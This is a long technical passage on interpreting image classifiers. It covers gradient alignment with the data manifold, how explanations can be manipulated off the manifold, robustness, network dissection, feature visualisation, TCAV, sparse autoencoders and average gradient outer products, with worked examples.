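The hypothesis explains ordinary networks less well, because the ordinary network here assigned noisy images a higher density than real ones. The simple penalty also did better than score matching, although it has no explicit connection to density. That ranking is uncertain, because when Srinivas and Fleuret varied the settings for score matching, the share of recognised images ranged from 41 to 86 percent among networks with an accuracy above 70 percent. Since the penalty is part of the score-matching objective, it could account for much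 of the improvement in both networks.

Srinivas and Fleuret conjecture that adversarial training has a similar effect to score matching. But adding the same function of the image to every logit changes the implicit density of images without changing the class probabilities of either original or altered images. The adversarial loss depends only on those probabilities, so it can't directly favour a good density model over a bad one. Score matching can, because it acts on the logits themselves.

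The same point limits a claim in *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026), which guides image generation with a robust classifier on the grounds that the classifier's gradients resist arbitrary manipulation. The claim is reasonable for the gradient of the loss, but anyone could still give a single logit of a robust network an arbitrary gradient without affecting the network's robustness.

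### The part of the gradient that accuracy leaves free

Another explanation divides the gradient into two parts. The on-manifold part is its projection onto the tangent space of the data manifold, and the off-manifold part is the remainder, which is perpendicular to the tangent space. In the two-pixel example, realistic images lie on the line through $(1, 0.5)$, and

$$(3.8, -5.6) = (0.8, 0.4) + 3\,(1, -2).$$

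The vector $(0.8, 0.4)$ lies along the line and $(1, -2)$ is perpendicular to it, so adding any multiple of $(1, -2)$ to the weights does not change the output for a realistic image. More generally, a classifier's outputs on the manifold determine how its score changes along the manifold, but not how the score changes when an input leaves the manifold. Training and test accuracy depend only on the outputs for realistic images, so two equally accurate classifiers can have gradients that differ greatly in the directions that leave the manifold.

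Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, show how a dishonest company could exploit this. Their invented bank scores applicants by gender and income, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, so the gradient reveals the discrimination. The bank then adds the tax each applicant paid as a third input. Everyone pays 40 percent of their income, so $0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{tax}$ is zero for every real applicant. Adding 1,000 times this quantity to the score changes no decision, but the weights for gender, income and tax become

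$$(0.9,\; 400.1,\; -1000).$$

An auditor who looked at this gradient would think that the bank cared almost entirely about money.

Anders and colleagues prove that if the data lie exactly on a $d$-dimensional manifold in a space with $D$ inputs, then for any classifier and any target explanation, there is another classifier with the same outputs on the manifold and a gradient close to the target. When the gradient and target are suitably scaled, their mean squared difference is at most $d/D$, which would be less than 0.01 for a 10-dimensional manifold of images with 1,024 pixels. The new classifier has different outputs on unrealistic inputs, so all of its gradients can differ from the original's. This includes the gradients of margins and probabilities, which adding the same function to every logit can't alter.

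In experiments with images of clothing, digits and everyday objects, they retrained networks so that the explanation for every image showed the number 42. On test images, the similarity between the explanation and this target was about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. The networks' accuracy changed by only about 0.2 percentage points. A single retrained network could produce misleading explanations with plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, and Integrated Gradients.

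Their remedy is to show only the on-manifold part. Projection gives $(0.9, 0.086, 0.034)$ for both the bank's original classifier and the altered one, and gender stands out again. Real images require first estimating the tangent space, either from an image's nearest neighbours in the training data or with an autoencoder. For CIFAR-10, this took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. The projected explanations were much harder to manipulate, even when Anders and colleagues trained networks specifically to manipulate them.

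The altered gradient still correctly describes the altered classifier. If an applicant's tax figure were wrong by one unit, the score would change by 1,000. But the auditor would be mistaken to assume that a large response to an impossible combination of inputs shows how the bank treats real applicants.

### How much of the gradient lies along the manifold

Bordt and colleagues measured the length of a gradient's on-manifold part as a fraction of the gradient's total length. On their digit images, this fraction averaged 0.31 for an ordinary network, 0.68 for an adversarially trained one, and about 0.1 for a random direction. Adversarial training also raised the fraction on the other image datasets they tried.

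They also tracked the fraction during training. It started no better than random, rose quickly, and then fell as the ordinary network fitted the labels more closely. Adversarial training prevented the fall. Networks trained on random labels also learned some of the manifold's structure, so visible structure in a gradient doesn't prove that a network has learned to tell the classes apart.

High accuracy doesn't guarantee alignment. Bordt and colleagues prove this with data on a curve, about half of which runs parallel to the first coordinate axis and the rest perpendicular to it. The class depends only on the sign of the first coordinate, and they construct a perfect classifier whose gradient always points along that axis. The gradient therefore lies in the tangent space for nearly half of the data and is perpendicular to it for nearly another half. The classifier's boundary is also midway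 between the closest examples of the two classes, as far from both as any boundary could be, so robustness alone doesn't guarantee alignment either.

### Robustness off the manifold

Srinivas and colleagues relate alignment to how a network responds to noise. They call a classifier off-manifold robust if perpendicular noise accounts for only a small share of its total response to noise. For small noise $u$, the score changes by about $g \cdot u$, where $g$ is the gradient. If $u$ is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, the average squared change is $\sigma^2\|g\|^2$. If one keeps only the perpendicular part of the noise, it is $\sigma^2\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2$. The off-manifold share is therefore

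$$\frac{\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2}{\|g\|^2},$$

which is also the measure of how far the gradient is from lying on the manifold. Applied to the averages from Bordt and colleagues, the formula gives a share of about 0.90 for the ordinary network and 0.54 for the robust one.

For small noise, off-manifold robustness and the alignment of gradients with the manifold are the same quantity, so one can't cause the other. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026), which uses robust networks to search for counterfactual images, nevertheless treats off-manifold robustness as the mechanism that forces gradients onto the manifold. This leaves unexplained why robust training reduces the off-manifold part of the gradient more than the on-manifold part.

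Srinivas and colleagues base their argument on a penalty on the gradient's squared length, which is the sum of the squared lengths of its on-manifold and off-manifold parts. Shrinking the on-manifold part makes the training data harder to fit, but shrinking the off-manifold part does not. In the two-pixel example, the penalty moves the weights from $(3.8, -5.6)$ to $(0.8, 0.4)$ without changing any output on a realistic image, and it begins to reduce the margins only after that. With a per-pixel limit, the weights would move to $(1, 0)$ instead, which still has a small off-manifold part. The argument therefore applies most cleanly to limits on the perturbation's length, which both teams used for adversarial training. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that robust training has this effect in deep networks.

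Their experiments support it. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several robust training methods and used an autoencoder to estimate a 128-dimensional tangent space at each image. The least robust networks responded more to random off-manifold changes than to on-manifold changes of the same size. As the robust training got stronger, the off-manifold response fell steadily while the on-manifold response stayed roughly constant. Beyond a certain strength, the on-manifold response fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply.

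To judge whether the networks' gradients looked natural, researchers compared them with the gradient of the log density of images, as estimated by a diffusion model. They measured similarity using the activations of another image network, a method that agrees well with human judgments. On CIFAR-10, similarity rose with robustness, peaked at an intermediate level and then declined. On ImageNet, it rose with the robustness of existing networks. When the researchers trained extremely robust networks on a version of ImageNet with 64-by-64-pixel images, both accuracy and similarity declined.

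They distinguish three regimes:

| Regime | Response off the manifold | Response along the manifold | Accuracy | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | High | Normal | High | Mostly noise |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Low | Normal | High | Resembles the object |
| Excessive robustness | Low | Low | Low | Resemblance fades |

The second regime is named after the Bayes optimal classifier, an ideal classifier that uses the true probability of each class for every input.

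### Would an ideal classifier respond only to the object?

A gradient can lie on the manifold without showing the object, because realistic changes to the background also lie on it. Srinivas and colleagues therefore divide each image into a signal and a distractor. The distractor is the largest set of pixels whose values are statistically independent of the class, and the signal is the remaining pixels. They claim that the gradient of an ideal classifier lies entirely on the signal.

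With equally common classes, the ideal classifier's gradient is

$$\nabla \log p(y=i \mid x) = \nabla \log p(x \mid y=i) - \sum_j p(y=j \mid x)\,\nabla \log p(x \mid y=j).$$

The proof assumes that the distractor entries of $\nabla \log p(x \mid y=j)$ are the same for every class $j$, in which case they cancel. But if $s$ is the signal and $d$ the distractor,

$$\log p(x \mid y) = \log p(s \mid y) + \log p(d \mid s, y),$$

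and only the last term depends on $d$. The cancellation is guaranteed if the distractor is independent of the class once the signal is known. The definition requires only that it is independent of the class on its own.

The suppressor example shows that the difference matters. Let $x_1 = z + d + e$ and $x_2 = d$, where $z$ is the class and $e$ is small normal noise with variance $\tau^2$, included so that every input has a well-defined probability. Since $x_2$ is independent of the class, it counts as the distractor. Yet the ideal classifier's log-odds are $2(x_1 - x_2)/\tau^2$, so the gradient is equally large for $x_1$ and $x_2$.

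Photographs could contain the same structure. Suppose two species of bird differ only in feather colour, and the lighting varies. The background doesn't indicate the species, but it shows the colour of the light, which helps a classifier work out the true colour of the feathers. In the experiment Srinivas and colleagues ran to support their claim, the distractor was a fixed letter A above or below a handwritten digit. An ordinary network already responded less to noise on the letter than on the digit, and adversarial training widened the gap considerably. But the letter doesn't help a classifier interpret the digit, so the experiment couldn't have revealed this problem.

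They make a similar claim about linear models with a penalty on squared weights, arguing that an input uncorrelated with the label must get a weight of zero. This is false for $x_1 = z + d$ and $x_2 = d$. Without the penalty, the weights $(1, -1)$ predict $z$ perfectly. If $d$ has a variance of 1 and one insists on a weight of zero for $x_2$, the smallest possible mean squared error is 0.5. With a penalty of strength $\lambda$, the best weights are

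$$w = \frac{(1+\lambda,\; -1)}{\lambda^2 + 3\lambda + 1}.$$

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Weight of $x_1$ | Weight of $x_2$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 98% |
| 9 | 0.092 | −0.009 | 87% |

The suppressor's weight never reaches zero, but it shrinks faster than the weight of $x_1$. As $\lambda$ grows, the direction of the weights approaches $(1, 0)$, which is the covariance of each input with the class, and the accuracy approaches the 84 percent that $x_1$ achieves alone. Cancelling noise adds to the penalty, so the classifier does much less of it when the penalty is strong. The same may happen in robust image networks, which would make their gradients look more like the places where the class is visible in the data. In this example, the classifier with the cleaner gradient is less accurate.

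### Better explanations or better-looking ones?

For small changes to the input, the noisy gradient of an ordinary network describes that network just as accurately as a recognisable gradient describes a robust one. The ordinary network does respond to noise-like patterns, which is why adversarial examples fool it. Adversarial training produces a different network with a different gradient, so it can't improve the explanation of a network already in use. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, it also reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 90.9 to 80.5 percent on CIFAR-10, and from 96.3 to 70.8 percent on ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet. The saliency maps became sparser, but they also changed more relative to changes in the network's output.

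People prefer recognisable maps. Bordt and colleagues showed participants 300 pairs of maps of CIFAR-10 images and asked which one highlighted the object better. Participants chose the gradient multiplied by the input (average on-manifold fraction 0.43) 217 times and the plain gradient (0.27) 36 times. But multiplying by the input copies some of the photograph into the map, which would make the object easier to see whatever the network was doing. In another task, participants judged which of two maps of the same digit was more structured, and chose the one with the larger on-manifold fraction 315 times and the other 143 times.

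In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, 65 participants found the maps of adversarially trained networks more sufficient and trustworthy when the networks also blurred some of their internal activations. The participants were judging the maps, and could have judged them the same way if they had come from another network. Bordt and colleagues treat alignment with the tangent space as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation, because even a random vector in that space looks structured.

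In an experiment that illustrates the danger, Srinivas and Fleuret replaced the pixels with the smallest gradients by the image's average colour and measured how well the ordinary network still classified the image. Its accuracy stayed higher when they chose the pixels using the gradients of the score-matched network, or of the one with the length penalty, than when they used its own gradients. The other networks' gradients evidently located the pixels that matter for recognising the object, but because they came from different networks, their better results can't be due to describing the ordinary network's particular responses.

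Research on privacy gives a better reason to think that recognisable gradients contain real information. In a model inversion attack, someone uses a face classifier's gradients to reconstruct the face of a person in its training data. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) found that these attacks work better when the loss gradients lie closer to the manifold of images that the attacker's generator can produce. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) compared 48 networks and found that the more robust ones generally had more recognisable gradients. In the adversarially trained networks, the gradients traced the eyes, nose and mouth. An attacker can use this structure to recover a face, so it isn't just something viewers read into the gradients. It shows that the network's score responds to realistic changes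 in a face, but not which of those changes decided a particular prediction.

One can also try to make maps recognisable by changing the explanation instead of the network. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2024), in *Manifold Integrated Gradients*, replace the straight path of Integrated Gradients with one along a manifold learned by an autoencoder. They report clearer maps that are harder to manipulate by altering the image. However, staying on the manifold doesn't remove the off-manifold part of the gradient. In the two-pixel example, the classifiers with weights $(3.8, -5.6)$ and $(0.8, 0.4)$ agree on every realistic image, and the path from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 0.5)$ never leaves the manifold. The attributions along this path add up to 1 for both classifiers, but they are 3.8 and $-2.8$ for the first and 0.8 and 0.2 for the second.

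Projecting the gradient onto the tangent space would give these two classifiers the same map. That helps someone who wants to know how realistic changes affect the score, but the map wouldn't show how differently the classifiers respond to an error in one pixel. If the second pixel's reading were 0.1 too high, the first classifier's margin would fall by 0.56, while the second's would rise by only 0.04.

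## How does a map of gradients differ from an account of what a network has learned?

A gradient map shows how one output responds to small changes in one input, whereas an account of learned features describes quantities that the network computes for every input, whether or not they affect a particular answer. Either can change while the other stays the same. The gradients of a robust face classifier can trace the eyes, nose and mouth, but they are not a list of the features the network has learned.

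### Detectors that a gradient map misses

Suppose a network has internal detectors for wheels, rear windows and cargo boxes, with outputs $w$, $r$ and $c$, and computes the logits

$$z_{\text{car}} = 2w + 3r, \qquad z_{\text{lorry}} = 2w + 3c.$$

The margin is $3r - 3c$, and its gradient is $3\nabla r - 3\nabla c$. The wheel detector raises both logits equally, so it cancels at every input. A saliency map of the margin would leave the wheels dark unless another detector also responded to those pixels. The map would be correct, since covering the wheels wouldn't change the margin. But the network has learned to detect wheels, and may need that detector to tell a car from a boat.

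Choosing a different score, such as the car logit, makes the wheels reappear in the gradient map, but it doesn't reveal the cargo-box detector if that detector is a ReLU unit that is off. Let the detector's output be $c = \max(0, u)$, where $u$ is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, and suppose $u = -0.4$ for a photograph of a car. Then $c$ and its gradient are both zero, so the detector contributes nothing to the input gradient of any output. A small enough change to the photograph keeps $u$ below zero, but a large one, such as adding a box behind the driver, could turn the detector on and change the answer to "lorry".

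The detectors alone don't determine the gradient either. Two networks could have the same three detectors but give them different weights in the logits, and their maps would differ. A network could even have a road-sign detector that no later layer uses. That detector would belong in a list of learned features, but it would never affect the gradient.

### Labelling the units of a network

Real networks do contain units that respond to wheels. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) shows a unit that detects bicycle wheels in an object classifier. Their method labels units automatically, using images in which most of the concepts, such as objects, parts and materials, have a mask showing which pixels they cover.

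A convolutional unit computes a number at each position in an image, which gives a coarse activation map. Bau and colleagues enlarge this map to the size of the mask and keep the positions where the activation exceeds a threshold, chosen so that only 0.5 percent of the unit's activations across the dataset are higher. If $M_k$ is the area that unit $k$ marks in an image and $L_c$ is the area that concept $c$ covers, the score is

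$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|},$$

where the sums run over images. For example, if a unit marks 100 pixels, wheels cover 200, and 60 pixels belong to both areas, the score is $60/240 = 0.25$.

A unit counts as a detector if its best score is above 0.04. This threshold is low, since two areas of equal size reach it when about 8 percent of each overlaps the other. But a unit marks so little of the dataset that even a good detector of a common concept can't score very high. Bau and colleagues also found that the networks ranked the same when the threshold was changed.

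People judged automatic labels for units in a version of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained to recognise scenes. They accepted 71 percent of these labels in the last convolutional layer, compared with 91 percent of labels written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted 37 and 82 percent respectively. These percentages cover only units whose meaning people had already agreed on. The labelling method also can't name a concept that is missing from its image collection.

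Network dissection lists units and their labels without using derivatives or requiring a choice of class, but it doesn't show how any unit affects the classifier's output.

One of their experiments also shows that two networks can have the same gradients but different units. They took the 256 outputs of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, $f(x)$, and applied a random rotation $Q$. If the rest of the network computes $g$, one can compensate by replacing it with $g'(r) = g(Q^{T}r)$, because

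$$g'(Qf(x)) = g(Q^{T}Qf(x)) = g(f(x)).$$

The rotated network therefore gives the same output as the original for every image, so its input gradients are also the same everywhere. But its units matched 80 percent fewer distinct concepts. Computing the input gradient for every possible image would not reveal this difference.

The rotation doesn't destroy any information, so a wheel signal that one unit carried is still present as a combination of many units. But the result suggests that training tends to align recognisable concepts with single units, contrary to the claim in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that random combinations of units are just as meaningful.

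### Following a unit's gradient for thousands of steps

Feature visualisation produces an image that strongly activates a chosen part of a network. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, start from random noise and repeatedly change the image to increase a unit's activation $h_k$. In its simplest form, each step is

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,\nabla h_k(x_t),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. They used a more elaborate version of this rule and ran it for 2,560 steps. The class images that Simonyan and colleagues generated came from a similar process, applied to a logit.

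The many steps change what the gradient can show. Take a unit with the activation

$$h = 10 - (x_1 - 3)^2 - (x_2 - 1)^2.$$

At the input $(3, 0)$ the gradient is $(0, 2)$. Its first component is zero because $x_1$ already has the value that activates the unit most. At $(0, 0)$ the gradient is $(6, 2)$. The two gradients differ because each describes how to increase the activation from its own input. Repeated small steps along the gradient from either input lead to $(3, 1)$, where the activation is highest and the gradient is zero. For a more complicated unit, different starting points can lead to different images.

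Taking the gradient of an internal unit instead of a logit also isolates one of the terms that sum to the logit's gradient, though the unit may itself combine several simpler ones.

Following the gradient alone produces noisy patterns that Olah and colleagues consider closely related to adversarial examples. They reduce the noise by changing how the optimiser represents the image and by shifting, scaling and rotating the image slightly at each step, so that the activation must stay high despite these changes. Other researchers use a generative model, which gives the most lifelike results but, as with counterfactual images, may add details that come from the generative model itself.

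A single visualisation of a unit can also mislead. For one unit in GoogLeNet, the first image suggested the top of a dog's head, with two eyes. Olah and colleagues then generated several images at once and rewarded differences between them. Some had no eyes, and the unit turned out to respond mainly to fur. It also responded strongly to a photograph of a spoon with a similar colour and texture. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars, so no single concept would describe it accurately.

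### How reliable are feature visualisations?

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) altered networks so that their visualisations showed unrelated pictures, while their accuracy on photographs stayed almost the same. An auditor therefore can't rely on visualisations alone if someone else supplied the network. For most researchers, it matters more whether visualisations are reliable when nobody has tampered with the network.

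Geirhos and colleagues generated a visualisation for each class in an ordinary GoogLeNet and compared the activations it caused with those caused by photographs. A visualisation of "cat" should activate many of the same units as photographs of cats. But in the first two thirds of the layers, its activations were only about as similar to those for cat photographs as the activations for photographs of other classes were. The similarity rose only in the last third.

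We should expect some difference, because a visualisation needn't have the lighting and background of a photograph. Geirhos and colleagues accept that early layers may differ for this reason, but argue that middle layers, which respond to object parts and complex shapes, should not. Their test covered only visualisations of classes in one network. It is good evidence that those visualisations activate the class through different intermediate features than photographs do, but weaker evidence about visualisations of a unit in an early layer.

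They also prove that knowing where a unit's activation is highest and lowest is generally not enough to predict it elsewhere, even if the unit is linear. Consider two units whose inputs range from 0 to 1:

$$h_1 = 0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2.$$

Both units have their maximum of 1 at $(1, 1)$ and their minimum of 0 at $(0, 0)$, so a perfect visualisation would be the same for both. However, their activations at $(1, 0)$ are 0.9 and 0.1, and their gradients, $(0.9, 0.1)$ and $(0.1, 0.9)$, distinguish them. Here the gradient at one input contains more information than the visualisation, but the visualisation can contain more if a unit is off at that input.

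The proof is about what the two extremes guarantee, but researchers usually look at other evidence too. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore a network rather than to confirm a hypothesis, and combining them with photographs from the dataset.

Photographs also seem to help people more than feature visualisations do. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested 767 units from nine networks. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that barely activated it, then chose which of two new photographs activated the unit more strongly. When the examples were photographs, participants were right about 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Feature visualisations were less helpful for every network for which the team generated them.

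The first version of the task was the easiest possible because it used the photographs that activated each unit most and least. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme photographs for two of the networks, accuracy fell sharply when the examples were photographs and nearly to chance when they were visualisations. So people who can recognise the images that activate a unit most may still understand little about how it responds to others.

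Adversarial training made the visualisations of a ResNet-50 more helpful, as one would expect if its gradients follow recognisable shapes, but photographs still helped much more. Newer and larger networks were no easier to understand than GoogLeNet. The study tested single units, so it doesn't show how well people understand combinations of units.

### Looking for features in combinations of units

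A unit that responds to cats, foxes and cars may be part of several features. One explanation is superposition: the network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction in activation space. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover these directions. It encodes an activation vector $a$ as a longer list of numbers $z$, most of which should be zero, and then reconstructs $a$:

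$$z = \sigma\big(W(a - b) + b'\big), \qquad a \approx b + \sum_k z_k d_k.$$

Here $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as the ReLU, and the optimiser adjusts $W$, $b'$ and the directions $d_k$. The vector $b$ is an offset, often close to the typical activation. Each $d_k$ is a candidate feature, and $z_k$ measures how strongly it is present. The method produces a dictionary of directions, which people or another model must still interpret.

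*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) applies sparse autoencoders to image encoders, image generators, and models that combine images with text. It reports valid and interpretable features, using several evaluations developed for the purpose.

A later comparison was less encouraging. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of sparse autoencoder on image-patch activations from three image encoders and three datasets. They then gave a language model text descriptions of the patches, along with one feature's activations, and prompted it to guess the concept and use that guess to predict the feature's activations on other images. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

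| Type of autoencoder | Features active at once | Variance reconstructed | Explanation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | About 50% | 93–99% | 0.15–0.35 |
| TopK, which keeps only the largest activations | About 20% | 90–99% | 0.02–0.16 |
| Matching pursuit, which selects features one at a time | About 0.8% | 89–99% | 0.28–0.43 |

All of the autoencoders reconstructed the activations well, but most features were hard to predict from their explanations. The standard autoencoders were hardly sparse, with about half of their features active at once. The low scores may also be partly due to the test, because a text description of a patch leaves out visual detail. Chiaburu and colleagues checked the procedure against human judgments and found a correlation of 0.62, but they used only 14 images, and the 95 percent confidence interval was 0.13 to 0.87.

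A second measure, which tests whether the images that activate a feature resemble one another, did not correlate with the explanation score and did not agree well with reconstruction or sparsity. An autoencoder chosen for doing well on one measure may therefore not do well on the others.

An accurate reconstruction doesn't show whether the network itself uses these features. Suppose wheels and rear windows always appear together, and their two directions give the activation $(1, 1)$. An autoencoder can describe this as two features, each with an activation of 1, or as one merged feature along $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ with an activation of about 1.41. Both descriptions reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the merged one has fewer active features and a smaller total activation, so training for sparsity favours it, even if later layers treat wheels and windows differently.

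*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) reports that autoencoders trained from different random starting points find different sets of features. It also cites work by Korznikov and colleagues in which random baselines matched fully trained autoencoders on tests of how well a few features predict a property of the input and whether editing features changes the model's output as intended. Madsen and colleagues advocate a rival approach, training language models to use named concepts from the start, and much of their evidence comes from language rather than images. Still, these results are a good reason not to assume that a feature belongs to the network just because an autoencoder found it.

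### Derivatives with respect to a concept

Google Research's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* acknowledges that its earlier pictures of neurons did not show how those neurons connect to what the network does. One way to connect them is to compute a gradient with respect to the activations instead of the pixels. Let $F(a)$ be the logit that the later layers compute from an activation vector $a$. By the chain rule, the input gradient is

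$$\nabla_x F(a(x)) = J^{T}\,\nabla_a F,$$

where row $k$ of the matrix $J$ is the gradient of unit $k$ with respect to the pixels. If a ReLU unit is off, its row is zero and it disappears from the input gradient. Its entry in $\nabla_a F$ can still be large, because this derivative asks what would happen if the unit's output rose, whatever caused the rise.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, use this derivative to test a concept that the user chooses, such as stripes. Their method, called TCAV, works as follows. The user collects images of striped things and a set of random images. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer, and the normal to its boundary, scaled to length 1, becomes the concept direction $v$. The sensitivity of class $k$ to the concept at an image $x$ is then

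$$S(x) = \nabla_a F_k(a(x)) \cdot v.$$

For example, if the gradient is $(2, -1)$ and the concept direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$, the sensitivity is $1.2 - 0.8 = 0.4$. A small step in the concept direction raises the logit by 0.4 times the step's length.

The TCAV score is the share of images of a class for which the sensitivity is positive. Even a random set of images produces a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training with different random images, typically 500 times. They keep the concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5. In GoogLeNet, stripes mattered for "zebra" and red for "fire engine". The concept "female" was highly relevant to "apron", although the training data had no "female" label.

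The researchers also tested TCAV in a case where they could estimate the right answer. They wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on versions of the data with different shares of wrong captions. They then removed the captions to see how much each network had relied on them. All four networks relied mainly on the picture for cabs, while the balance between picture and caption varied for cucumbers. The TCAV scores closely followed these results.

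Fifty people answered the same question using saliency maps for two of the networks, made with Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. They correctly identified whether the picture or the caption was more important only 52 percent of the time, and they were about as confident when wrong as when right. This comparison favours TCAV, because its user had already named the two candidates and received a number for each, but that is also an advantage when someone has a definite hypothesis to test.

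TCAV helped explain why a network that grades diabetic eye disease often rated mild cases as moderate. The network's logit for mild disease was sensitive to a kind of aneurysm that is more common in moderate cases. A doctor who saw this result said she would want the network to give the aneurysms less importance for mild disease.

The concept direction is the weight vector of a linear classifier, so it can give weight to suppressor variables, as can the filters that Haufe and colleagues describe. Suppose one activation is $a_1 = s + d$ and another is $a_2 = d$, where $s$ is $+1$ for striped images and $-1$ for others, and $d$ is unrelated noise. The best classifier subtracts $a_2$ from $a_1$, so the concept direction is $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$. If a logit is $-a_2$, its sensitivity to "stripes" is 0.71 for every image and its TCAV score is 1. Yet adding stripes changes only $a_1$, so the logit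 stays the same. Kim and colleagues' test may not catch this error, because training again with other random images would find roughly the same direction.

### Which learned features affect this output?

The same derivative can estimate how much each sparse-autoencoder feature contributes to one answer. Removing feature $k$ changes the activation by $-z_k d_k$. To first order, the logit therefore falls by

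$$A_k = z_k\,\big(\nabla_a F \cdot d_k\big).$$

This formula uses the decoder's direction $d_k$, which describes how the activation changes when the feature is present. It therefore avoids the problem with the concept direction above, if the autoencoder has found the right features.

Suppose an autoencoder exactly recovers the wheel, rear-window and cargo-box detectors from the earlier network. For one photograph of a car, their activations are 1.5, 1 and 0, so the car logit is 6 and the lorry logit is 3. In the table, the derivative is the effect of increasing a feature by one unit, and the contribution is the derivative multiplied by the feature's activation.

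| Feature | Activation | Derivative of car logit | Contribution to car logit | Derivative of margin | Contribution to margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Rear window | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Cargo box | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 0 |

The wheel feature accounts for half of the car logit but none of the margin over "lorry". The cargo-box feature contributes nothing to either because the image has no cargo box, but the margin's derivative with respect to that feature is $-3$, so the margin would fall if one appeared. The input gradient misses this because the cargo-box detector is off. The contributions show what produced the answer, but finding out what could change it also requires the derivatives.

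The contributions are exact here because the logits are linear in the features. In a deep network, more nonlinear layers may follow the features, and the estimate can then miss a feature whose effect has levelled off. If the car logit were $2\min(w, 1) + 3r$, the estimated contribution of wheels at $w = 1.5$ would be zero, although removing them would lower the logit by 2.

The features also leave out whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. If this remainder is $\varepsilon$, its first-order effect on the logit is $\nabla_a F \cdot \varepsilon$. Even a small remainder can matter if it points in a direction the logit is very sensitive to, so a high reconstruction score doesn't guarantee that the listed features account for the answer.

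Removing a feature and computing the output again is therefore a useful check. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) suppressed selected features in a network that identifies types of aircraft and measured the effect on its logits, margins and confidence. Several features matched recognisable parts of aircraft and were relevant to the class. Others responded to a mixture of things, and the features located parts only coarsely.

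Removing a feature avoids the linear approximation, but it can produce an activation that no real image would cause. Madsen and colleagues argue that such edits are valid only if they stay within the range of values that occurred in training. Setting the wheel feature to zero is reasonable if many training photographs have no visible wheels. It is less informative if a car's other features never appeared without its wheels in training, because the network's later layers may then respond in ways unrelated to how it classifies ordinary cars.

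## Can gradients taken at many inputs recover the learned features?

The gradient at a photograph of a car misses a cargo-box detector that is off in that photograph. Photographs of lorries turn the detector on, so gradients from many inputs should together show more than any one of them. But a plain average of gradients can hide this, because positive and negative entries cancel. The average gradient outer product avoids the problem by multiplying each gradient by its own transpose before averaging:

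$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^{T}.$$

For any direction $v$ of length 1,

$$v^{T} G\, v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(\nabla f(x_i)\cdot v\big)^2,$$

which is the average squared slope of the score along $v$. The eigenvector of $G$ with the largest eigenvalue is therefore the direction in which small changes affect the score most, averaged over the data. Each diagonal entry is the mean squared derivative for one input coordinate, so the diagonal works like a saliency map for a whole dataset.

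### One relevant direction

Suppose the score depends on only one combination of the inputs, so that $f(x) = g(u \cdot x)$ for some vector $u$ of length 1. By the chain rule, $\nabla f(x) = g'(u\cdot x)\,u$, and

$$G = \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g'(u\cdot x_i)^2\Big)\, u u^{T}.$$

The gradient is zero wherever $g$ is flat, so it contains no information about $u$ there. But $G$ still recovers $u$ unless $g$ is flat at every input in the average.

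For example, let $f = \max(0,\; 0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2 - 1)$, with independent standard normal inputs. The gradient is zero at the origin and at most other inputs, but it is $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ at about 16 percent of them. $G$ is then about $0.16\,uu^{T}$, and its only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue is $u$. The matrix doesn't show the threshold of 1. It also doesn't show whether the score rises or falls along $u$, since $u$ and $-u$ have the same outer product.

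If the score depends on several combinations of the inputs, every gradient is a mixture of those combinations. $G$ then separates the subspace that affects the score from the directions that never do. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, call such functions low-rank and list several other names that arose because researchers in different fields studied them separately.

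### The right plane, but not the features within it

Take ten independent standard normal inputs and the score $f = x_1 x_2$. The gradient is $(x_2, x_1, 0, \dots, 0)$, and its mean is zero. In the outer product, the entries for the first two inputs are

$$\begin{pmatrix} x_2^2 & x_1x_2 \\ x_1x_2 & x_1^2 \end{pmatrix},$$

which average to the identity matrix. All other entries are zero, so $G$ correctly picks out the two inputs that matter.

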